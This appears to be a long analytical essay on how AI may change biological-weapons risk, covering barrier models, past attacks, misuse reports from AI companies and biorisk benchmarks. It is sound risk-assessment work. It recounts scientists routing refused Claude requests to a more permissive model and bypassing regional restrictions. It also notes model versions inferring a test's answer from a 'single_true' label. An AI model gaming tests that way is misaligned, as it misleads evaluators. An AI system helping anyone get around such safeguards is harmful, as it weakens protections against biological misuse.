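### How the barriers interact

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single step currently blocks every attempt, and that removing one wouldn't guarantee success. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but an attacker has to get through every slice.

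Suppose an attacker must pass three barriers and has an independent 10% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose an AI system raises the chance of passing some of these barriers to 50%.

| Barriers at which the chance rises to 50% | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.5% |
| Two | 2.5% |
| All three | 12.5% |

Each improvement multiplies the overall chance by five, but lowering the first barrier adds 0.4 percentage points while lowering the last adds 10. An analyst who studied each barrier separately and added up the results would predict an increase of 1.2 points, about a tenth of the true increase of 12.4.

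This makes it hard to say which AI system is responsible for the risk. If three models are released in turn and each lowers a different barrier by the same amount, the first two look almost harmless when their developers assess them, and the third appears to add most of the danger compared with the models already available. Defenders can benefit from the same arithmetic, because once all three barriers are weak, restoring any one of them to 10% cuts the overall chance from 12.5% to 2.5%.

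### Where independence fails

Real barriers aren't independent, because the same person has to get through all of them. If one attacker in ten is capable and has a 55% chance of passing each of the three barriers, while the other nine have a 5% chance, the average at each barrier is still 10%. But about 1.7% of attackers get through all three, and nearly all of those are the capable ones. That is 17 times the 0.1% that an analyst would get by multiplying the averages.

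An AI system given to everybody might raise the weaker attackers' chance at one barrier from 5% to 50% and do nothing for the capable ones. A trial of that step would show average success rising from 10% to about 50%. The overall risk would rise only from about 1.68% to 1.78%, because the weaker attackers would still usually fail at the other two barriers, but multiplying the averages would suggest a fivefold increase. An average result from a trial can therefore be a poor guide to risk unless the evaluators also report who improved.

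Persistence also links the barriers, because attackers who don't give up are more likely to succeed both in the laboratory and in the rest of the operation. To estimate how long attackers would keep trying, Righetti uses a rough rule that half of them drop out each time the required effort doubles. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, if the attempts are independent. An AI system that kept a discouraged beginner going could therefore add to the risk even if its technical advice were ordinary. A trial with a fixed length and paid participants would probably miss this effect.

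AI can also lower several barriers at once. A general model that improves at scientific reasoning may, in the same release, get better at explaining laboratory work, finding research and planning a project. In that case, the bottom row of the table above is a more realistic scenario than the second row, and an assessment that changes one barrier while holding the others fixed will understate the risk.

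Sometimes overcoming one obstacle makes another worse. A larger team has more skills but is harder to keep secret. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back state weapons programmes and has probably held back terrorists too. If AI systems could eventually do the work of a large scientific team, a small group would no longer have to choose between skill and secrecy. Sandbrink presented this as a longer-term possibility. Most tests now in use would not detect it, because they examine one task at a time.

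### More attackers or worse attacks

AI can add risk by giving existing skills to more people, which mostly increases the number of attempts and their chance of success. It can also enable the most capable actors to do worse things than they could before, which increases the harm from each success. Righetti's main scenario concerns wider access to known skills, and his estimates rise further when he adds the discovery of new agents.

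Sandbrink linked these two effects to two kinds of AI. He expected large language models, the general systems behind chatbots, mainly to widen access, because they can explain existing knowledge to non-experts, suggest plans and help when an experiment fails. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or genetic sequences, that help scientists design proteins or other biological material. They require expertise to use, and he expected them mainly to extend what experts can do, possibly to the point of designing pathogens worse than any found in nature.

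A higher ceiling on harm could also change which actors want biological weapons. Sandbrink points out that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. If design tools made such weapons more predictable, states might find them more attractive. The number of attempts would then grow, along with the harm from each one.

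He called most of this speculative. The design tools of 2023 could create only fairly simple proteins with a single function. The field has grown quickly since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Some models can now generate genes and longer stretches of genetic sequence. The number of tools is a poor measure of danger, though, because most of them have nothing to do with pathogens and a design made on a computer still has to work in a laboratory.

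The division between the two kinds of AI is also becoming less clear. Sandbrink expected language models to let non-experts operate design tools in ordinary language, and perhaps to become better at design than the specialised tools. Design tools could widen access by themselves if their designs worked the first time, without skilled testing. If the two kinds of AI converge, more people could cause greater harm, which is the worst of the four cases in his diagram.

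Specialised tools are much harder to evaluate than chatbots. Smith and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explain that a test of whether a tool can design harmful proteins is useless for one that assembles genomes. Universities and firms of every size build biological tools, whereas a handful of companies build the leading language models. Some of the best biological tools need fairly little computing power to train, so a rule that selects models for testing on that basis would miss them.

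They also say that nobody yet knows which step is the biggest bottleneck, and that it probably varies by actor. Tools that reduce the resources needed to make a known agent would help a poorly funded group most, while a state might gain more from tools for designing a new one. They recommend starting with cheaper assessments, based on published research and expert interviews, and building tests only for the types of tool that look risky. This avoids some dangerous testing, but the assessment then depends on experts who disagree.

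### Which actors matter most

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson use a simple mathematical model to compare the risk from many weak actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. They assume that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. On these assumptions, they conclude that a powerful actor is the more likely source of a biological event, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

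A cruder example shows why. In it, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at each step, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try once.

| Steps required | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Removing a step barely changes how often strong actors succeed, because they would almost certainly have passed it, but it makes weak actors succeed ten times as often. If AI systems could do a step for the user, this would effectively remove it, and the main source of danger could shift from states to individuals within a few model releases.

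One very difficult step can make strong actors the likelier source of harm. Suppose that in the three-step case only one weak actor in 10,000 could pass the last step, compared with half of the strong ones. The weak actors' expected successes fall from 10 to 0.01, while the strong actors still have about four. Montague (2023) builds on this point in a reply, noting that Sandberg and Nelson themselves had said that a step much harder than the others might invalidate their conclusion. According to Montague, they concluded that amateurs, as a class, pose most of the danger, but their abstract names powerful actors as the likelier source unless the chain of steps is short.

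The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the chain contains one dominant obstacle or several moderate ones. Righetti's experts leaned towards several. Even a settled answer would only identify who is most likely to succeed if they tried, and many states that could build such a weapon choose not to.

### The objection that the paths were speculative

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence in December 2024 and found that it did not support the popular concern about two proposed paths to harm. In the first, language models help people find information and plan an attack. In the second, specialised tools help them create harmful agents. The reviewers judged the research on both paths to be young and often speculative, with weak or poorly reported methods.

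They mainly criticised the research on the first path for stopping too early. Finding information is an early step in the chain, and they knew of no study that connected it to the later ones. One of the four studies they examined did not compare AI with the internet. The other three found either no statistically significant uplift or, in Anthropic's case, a "minor uplift" of unclear significance. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, had taken part in all three.

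They argued that even the best specialised tools often disappointed in practice, that using them took expertise, and that the data needed to improve them were scarce and expensive. They knew of no case in which such a tool had caused harm, and described the danger as a future risk rather than an immediate one. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, to pay more attention to AI built specifically for biology, and to use proper controls.

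Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) kept these conclusions in the conference version. They acknowledged that newer reasoning models had raised doubts about whether companies' risk levels still held. They also mentioned a new benchmark on solving laboratory problems as one possible way to test that path.

Later work has provided the requested whole-chain analysis. Righetti's model runs from the number of possible attackers to the number of deaths, so anyone who disagrees with it can say which step they think is wrong. But he rates the available evidence as weak on laboratory success, how many people would try, and whether a release would grow into an epidemic.

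The trial of mid-2025 models mentioned earlier also tested the link between advice and laboratory work, so the complaint that nobody had tested it no longer holds. The trial found no significant effect, which supports Peppin and colleagues' caution about treating information as the main obstacle.

Their conclusion that language models add little to an internet search has held up less well. They based it on systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and limited it to the models then available. Chin compares it with a later study, which found that recent models can give significant guidance to someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The protocol-writing result described earlier also counts against it. These results concern knowledge and planning, so they weaken the objection for the early steps but not for the physical ones.

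The objection remains strongest for specialised tools. Peppin and colleagues expected scarce data to make progress in these tools slow and irregular. The number of tools has grown rapidly since then, but that doesn't show whether they have become more useful to an attacker. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says of AI biorisk as a whole that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

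## Past biological attacks and detected misuse of AI

A few attackers have already faced these barriers. Righetti describes bioterrorist attacks as historically very rare. The three best-known attackers outside any state programme killed a total of five people with biological agents, and no such attacker is known to have started an epidemic.

### What the attackers had and what they achieved

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food at restaurants near their commune in rural Oregon, hoping to keep other residents from voting in a county election. The commune had its own medical staff and facilities. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

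Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, had far greater ambitions. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but caused no confirmed cases of disease. It had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and police raided its premises within days.

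In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, possibly to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had no organisation and needed very little money, but he had decades of specialised experience and legal access to a suitable laboratory, both of which Aum lacked.

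The richest attacker did the least biological harm, so money didn't determine these outcomes. But the attackers also had different aims. The Rajneeshees wanted people to stay at home for a day, and some of the anthrax letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which suggests the sender wanted to alarm more than to kill. Only Aum wanted mass death. None of the three combined Aum's aims with the skill that the FBI attributed to Ivins, so we can't tell from these cases what such an attacker would achieve.

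The absence of deliberate epidemics sets only a loose upper limit on the baseline risk. If the yearly chance of one were 0.1%, the chance of fifty years without one would be 95%. At 1% a year it would be about 60%, and at 6% about 5%. The record therefore rules out a high yearly chance but can't distinguish between two low ones that differ tenfold. Expert opinion hasn't helped much. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, although insurgents in Iraq did use chlorine in bombs in 2007, and a single outcome can't refute a 50% forecast in any case.

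### Why there have been so few

There have been almost no successful biological attacks, and three explanations fit that history. Few people may want to attack with disease. More people may want to, but few may be able. Or few may try because they expect to fail, and choose a bomb or a gun instead. These explanations imply very different effects of AI. The invented figures below use the same starting chance of a successful attack, 0.1% a year, for each explanation.

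| Why attacks are rare | Attempts without AI | Success rate without AI | What AI changes | Yearly chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people want to | One in 500 years | 50% | Success rate rises to 60% | 0.12% |
| Few people are able to | One a year | 0.1% | Success rate rises to 1% | 1% |
| Few try because they expect to fail | One in 10 years | 1% | Success rate rises to 10%, and five times as many people try | 5% |

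If biological attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, the rare person who tries is probably skilled already, and AI adds little. AI could matter a lot if attacks are rare because people lack the ability, and it matters most if people hold back because they expect to fail, since better odds then lead to more attempts as well as more successes. An AI system might increase attempts even without being useful, if it convinced people that they could succeed.

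Failed attempts help to tell these explanations apart. If someone tried every year and nearly always failed, police should have found many botched laboratories and half-finished plans, but the public record contains few. This is only weak evidence against there being many determined but unskilled people, because someone who gives up after a month leaves no trace. The anthrax letters suggest that motive matters, since thousands of scientists have had comparable training and access and almost none have used them to attack anyone. Aum's record is harder to explain by motive. The group wanted to kill, failed with biological weapons and killed people with chemical ones, as it would if it chose weapons by whether they worked.

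Righetti guesses that, among people able to make a virus without being stopped, about 0.3 in a million of those with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, and 0.03 in a million science graduates. When he assumes capable AI help, he keeps the rate for doctorates the same and doubles the rate for graduates. The doubling is a modest allowance for people who are now deterred by the difficulty. It is a judgement, since nobody has measured how many people are deterred.

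### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The explanation based on ability relies heavily on tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the Soviet and American weapons programmes with smaller efforts, including Aum's, and argues that written methods leave out much of what makes the work succeed. The missing knowledge is held by individuals and by teams that have learned to work together over years, so it transfers slowly even when documents and equipment change hands freely. Management matters too, because secrecy and internal rivalry hinder learning, and a clandestine group can't avoid secrecy. On this view, being able to buy equipment and recruit graduates wasn't enough for Aum to build a working programme.

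Seven scientists connected with SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, replied to arguments of this kind in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They arrange these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Following a procedure in the right order and recognising common faults take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills.

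As evidence that these skills are common, Jia and colleagues cite about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022, 7,500 students a year in an international competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers who have edited bacteria at home. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn ordinary laboratory work, though most of them learned it from teachers, in a stocked laboratory, on exercises chosen because beginners can do them. The number of biology graduates doesn't settle the disputed question of whether a dangerous path requires anything harder.

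Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio are also partly discussing different attackers, so each could be right about their own case. Her main cases are organisations trying to produce weapons, where much of the difficulty was coordinating specialists. SecureBio is concerned with a non-expert who takes the simplest available path and has no team to coordinate or large facility to run.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that tacit knowledge is a barrier, using an example from chemistry. A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex syntheses to build an explosive. They think safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes do difficult practical work alone, but it is known because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how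 many others failed. Living material may also be harder to work with than chemicals. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares viruses to complex machines, and other scientists add that producing a viable one takes repeated hands-on work as well as knowledge and equipment. Laboratory trials test more directly how much of a barrier this practical work is.

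Even if SecureBio is right in this dispute, AI does not necessarily add more risk. If a novice can learn the necessary skills in a few months from existing courses and videos, the baseline risk is higher than many people assume, and an AI teacher can add less at that step. Attacks would then have to be rare because few people want to carry them out, or because of some other obstacle. If the skills are hard to teach, the baseline risk is lower and a model that could teach them would add a great deal of risk, but written advice alone might not be enough to teach them. Evidence that laboratory work is easy is therefore a better argument for strengthening other defences, such as screening of orders, than for blaming AI.

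### Working scientists on Claude

Historians mostly learn about attackers after an attack or an arrest, but an AI company can see projects while people are still working on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five biological cases among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it knows of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

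In all five cases, working scientists or the services that supplied them bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its AI model, Claude. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Who used Claude | The research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | Changing chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spreads better and evades immunity | Later edited research documents, and wrote much of the code that sent refused requests elsewhere | Blocked the original grant application |
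| One researcher, over several weeks | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| A customer of a reseller with more than a dozen clients | How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers as a stated aim | Helped to build both | Largely let the work proceed |
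| A researcher on a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

Most dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon, and Anthropic also designed its classifier, an automatic filter on requests, with novices in mind. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded because the filter was not meant to stop expert users or work on new compounds. A test with novices can't show what a model adds for a virologist who already has a laboratory, staff and a grant. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models.

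Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift only for the bird flu researcher. It judged the help "primarily clerical" and much smaller than a stronger model would have given. The grant application drafted in an hour is more impressive, but writing is usually a small part of a research project, and the scientist presumably could have written the application without Claude. Saving a week on a proposal adds nothing to the risk if the funder rejects it, and perhaps very little if the experiments then take three years. The total could be large if a scientist saves that much time on every task for several years, but these cases cover too short a period to tell whether this happens.

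The chikungunya case also shows that one company's refusals may achieve little. When Claude refused requests, the platform's developer built a system to pass them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The refusals changed which model the scientists used but may have had little effect on the research, and this kind of substitution complicates the choice of baseline. Refusals did have an effect in the bird flu case, where the researcher settled for weaker models.

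### What the researchers intended

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, and gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

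The example is a good reason not to take an innocent explanation at face value, but if hidden weapons research and ordinary research look the same in a chat, an investigator can't tell from the chat which one it is. Evading the regional restrictions is also weak evidence of intent, because everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to do it, including people working on crop disease. The toxin researcher's request to keep the descriptions of the agents vague is more informative. Suppose that 1% of such projects serve a weapons programme, and that 80% of those ask for vague descriptions, compared with 20% of ordinary projects, whose scientists may be protecting unpublished results. The request then raises the chance that a project serves a weapons programme from 1% to about 4%, which is enough to justify an investigation but far too low to conclude that it does.

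Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. This figure is therefore not a count of suspected weapons projects. It also provides no evidence about terrorists, because the search covered state institutions.

In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published facts don't establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers, though Weber may know more than Anthropic published. Anthropic itself concludes that state actors of concern run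 significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. It says the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently making a biological threat imminent.

### People who asked ChatGPT openly

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons and poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. One user received detailed instructions for a poison and then reportedly mentioned killing their parents, according to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the same investigation. Users put similar questions to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Some of the ChatGPT users came fairly close to announcing a wish to build a biological weapon, although Jacob Klein,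 Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* that nobody does so "in a comic book kind of way".

Some of these people look much more like the novices in the tests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that a few received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and US law did not require it to. As a result, there is no public record of anyone checking whether these users had materials, a laboratory or a plan.

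The two companies' reported users probably differ partly because the cases became public in different ways. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which favours sophisticated users. The newspaper relied on current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and weapons researchers, and its examples were mostly people who had said something alarming. Neither group is a random sample of misuse, so nobody can infer from them whether scientists or novices are the bigger problem.

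The requests are only weak evidence against the simplest version of the view that nobody wants to do this. Asking takes almost no effort, and Realitatea notes that the newspaper could not tell whether people were in earnest or testing the chatbot's limits. Of several hundred people who type such a question, most may be curious, some may be writing fiction and a few may be dangerous. An arrest would be better evidence of intent. The business magazine Inc., citing the Indian Express, reports that Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to use a toxin in crowded places, and recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. The report does not establish what he learned from the chatbot or whether he needed it, and his medical training means he was not a novice.

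### What a chat history leaves out

Chat records are good evidence of who asks for help, what they want help with and how they try to get round refusals. Occasionally they also show how the work went. Anthropic's report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. No benchmark would reveal this pattern of an attacker failing and returning to the model for advice before trying again.

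The records can't show how the same people would have done without the model, because Anthropic's investigators see only the actor with AI. They can compare the model's help with what an expert would have known, or note that a task took an hour, but they then have to judge how much difference the model made. Users' own descriptions of their work aren't fully reliable either. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an October 2026 report by OpenAI on covert propaganda, whose operators used ChatGPT to look for incidents they could falsely claim as their own work. OpenAI could check some of the propaganda against published articles and politicians' remarks, and rated the operation's impact on a scale, but a biological project may leave nothing to check for years.

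Undetected misuse is the largest gap in this evidence. Anthropic's investigators found the chikungunya platform after the filter blocked a grant application, but the platform normally sent its traffic through a service that did not retain the content. Private use of an open-weight model leaves no record with any company. The number of detected cases also depends on how hard a company looks, so a rise from five cases to ten could mean more misuse or better detection. An analyst can use the known cases to add actors or paths that existing threat models have missed, such as the working scientists here, but not to estimate how many attempts occur each year.

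## Benchmarks: what the model can do by itself

A developer can run a benchmark before releasing a model, whereas evidence of misuse appears only after people have started using it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that a model attempts without a human partner. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are also the only tests whose results are easy to compare between companies and over time.

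### From a barrier to a question

A benchmark is relevant to a threat model when its questions represent a barrier to causing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, hypothesises that one of the main barriers for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI therefore gives the model four written tests of these abilities and compares its scores with those of specialists. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of a specialist who does better than 80% of the others.

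| Test | Content | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 questions on errors inserted into published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
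| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on procedures from scientists' own laboratories | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The company treats it as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Comparing the model with specialists makes sense if novices are held back because no specialist will help them. A model that solves problems as well as a virologist could then replace one, at least for questions that can be put in writing. But the 80th percentile is an arbitrary cutoff, and some of the panels were small. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 people, so two or three of them determine where it falls.

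*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's methods, says that each test should measure one specific capability. However, a post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that scores on many benchmarks are highly correlated across subjects. A rise in a virology score may therefore partly reflect general improvement in the model's abilities.

Other benchmarks address other barriers, such as the expertise that people need to use specialised biological software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are models that can operate other programs. They found that the agents could manage the first steps of choosing and running such tools. This supports Sandbrink's expectation that language models would let non-experts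 operate this software. Lee and colleagues recommend further tests of whether agents can also use the tools to design something.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test focuses on practical laboratory work with viruses. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than the other two benchmarks that companies used most in 2025. One of those, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often resembles a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, covers general research tasks and includes the original version of ProtocolQA.

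Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards one wrote and reviewed the questions. They aimed for problems that come up in real work and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but excluded openly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows skill close to what an attacker might need, but doesn't show that the model knows how to make a particular weapon.

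Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get the mark, a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

The 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, with internet access and questions in their own specialties. The strict marking lowers scores and magnifies small differences. If errors were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get a six-statement question entirely right about 22% of the time, and someone who was right 90% of the time would score about 53%. A score may therefore more than double when accuracy on each statement rises by only 12 percentage points.

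In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and METR reports that it outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model, released that June. Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's own run, which left out questions the model refused. But on a SecureBio test of very rare specialist knowledge, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 61.6% compared with 67.6%.

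### Ruling danger out

Benchmarks were most useful when models did badly on them, because developers could then use them as rule-out tests. If a model failed at tasks much easier than causing the real harm, the developer could treat that as evidence that the model couldn't help to cause the harm. The developer learns much less when a model passes such a test.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous help. A dangerous model would pass a benchmark 95% of the time, but the benchmark is fairly easy, so a harmless model would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 3%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%.

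According to the post from METR, companies could use this reasoning to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts, but benchmarks alone are no longer enough. People often call such a benchmark "saturated", which can mean that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from another. It can also mean that models have outscored experts, so the test can't be used to rule out danger even if there is plenty of room for higher scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because the model had outscored experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and later models have indeed scored higher. Anthropic's description was still reasonable in the second sense.

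Many older benchmarks have saturated. Ho and Berg plotted scores on 11 biology and chemistry tests, using data that included a 2025 comparison by the researcher Lenni Justen. In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of the tests and were approaching the maximum score.

An overall score can also hide progress once most of the questions have become easy. If every recent model correctly answers the same 80 questions out of 100, a rise from 84 to 92 looks small, but the model has gone from 4 of the 20 hard questions to 12. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, addresses this problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. It found that many tasks no longer provide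 information about ability, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. The difficult tasks are in theory relevant to real-world risks, which makes the gains more worrying than the totals suggest, but a theoretical link to harm is weaker evidence than a demonstrated one.

Harder tests can again help rule out more advanced dangers. OpenAI uses four for its "Critical" level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job without human help. The model has to predict the results of biological experiments, mostly ones with unpublished data. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of how changes to a protein affect its function, where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it may also have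 limited ability to design new threats. But a low score can't rule out much if nobody knows what score would indicate danger, and OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds are difficult to set. It based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

A model's failure on a test also rules out danger only if an attacker needs the ability being tested. When refusals are counted as correct, Astra missed the expert threshold on only one of the four tests in the table, ProtocolQA. This low score is less reassuring than it looks because the questions involve finding errors inserted into published procedures, and Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI was right not to let this result outweigh the other three.

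### What a high score leaves out

Benchmarks leave out the person using the model. In a benchmark, a specialist who knows which details matter gives the model a complete description of the problem. A novice may not notice a problem, may describe it badly, or may be unable to tell good advice from bad. METR's post suggests that many people are slow to learn how to use these systems well, and 40% of participants in one laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

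Written tests also leave out physical work. Ho and Berg discuss two objections from sceptics that such tests can't answer. The first is that some tacit knowledge is manual skill, which comes only with practice. The second is that the work requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated, because virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. On the second, they note that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories. Neither reply shows that a model can help a novice complete the work. Ho and Berg conclude that answering the sceptics will probably require physical trials, though they doubt that even those would fully settle the question.

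In the formula for expected harm, a benchmark score is evidence only about P, the chance of success, and not about anyone's intent. Even for P, it covers only the steps that the questions represent.

The baseline for marginal risk is what a novice could do with other resources, not how well experts score. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices would presumably do worse, so the exact figure isn't needed to see that the model offers something here. The gain over models already available is much smaller. Astra scored about four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, so most of what it offers at this step was available before its release.

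Flaws in a test can also raise a score. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test wasn't supposed to reveal that only one would bind, but some intermediate versions of the model inferred it from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI also retired a test that scored designs using another computer model's predictions, because a high score could mean that the AI system had just copied that model's mistakes.

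Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders knew too little about most of the other tests to interpret them. In one trial, Anthropic set its level of concern at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, without saying what range the scores could take. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not released any biological results. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects dangerous information, but thought that companies also left out harmless details and had an incentive to test lightly.

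This criticism, made in June 2025, is now partly out of date. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual tests in the OpenAI evaluations they reviewed, but the company's report on Astra gives a threshold for each biological test. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies, run with identical settings, so readers no longer have to rely on each company's own choice of tests. Ho and Berg's main conclusion has held up better. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule out the danger.

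### When a score is too low

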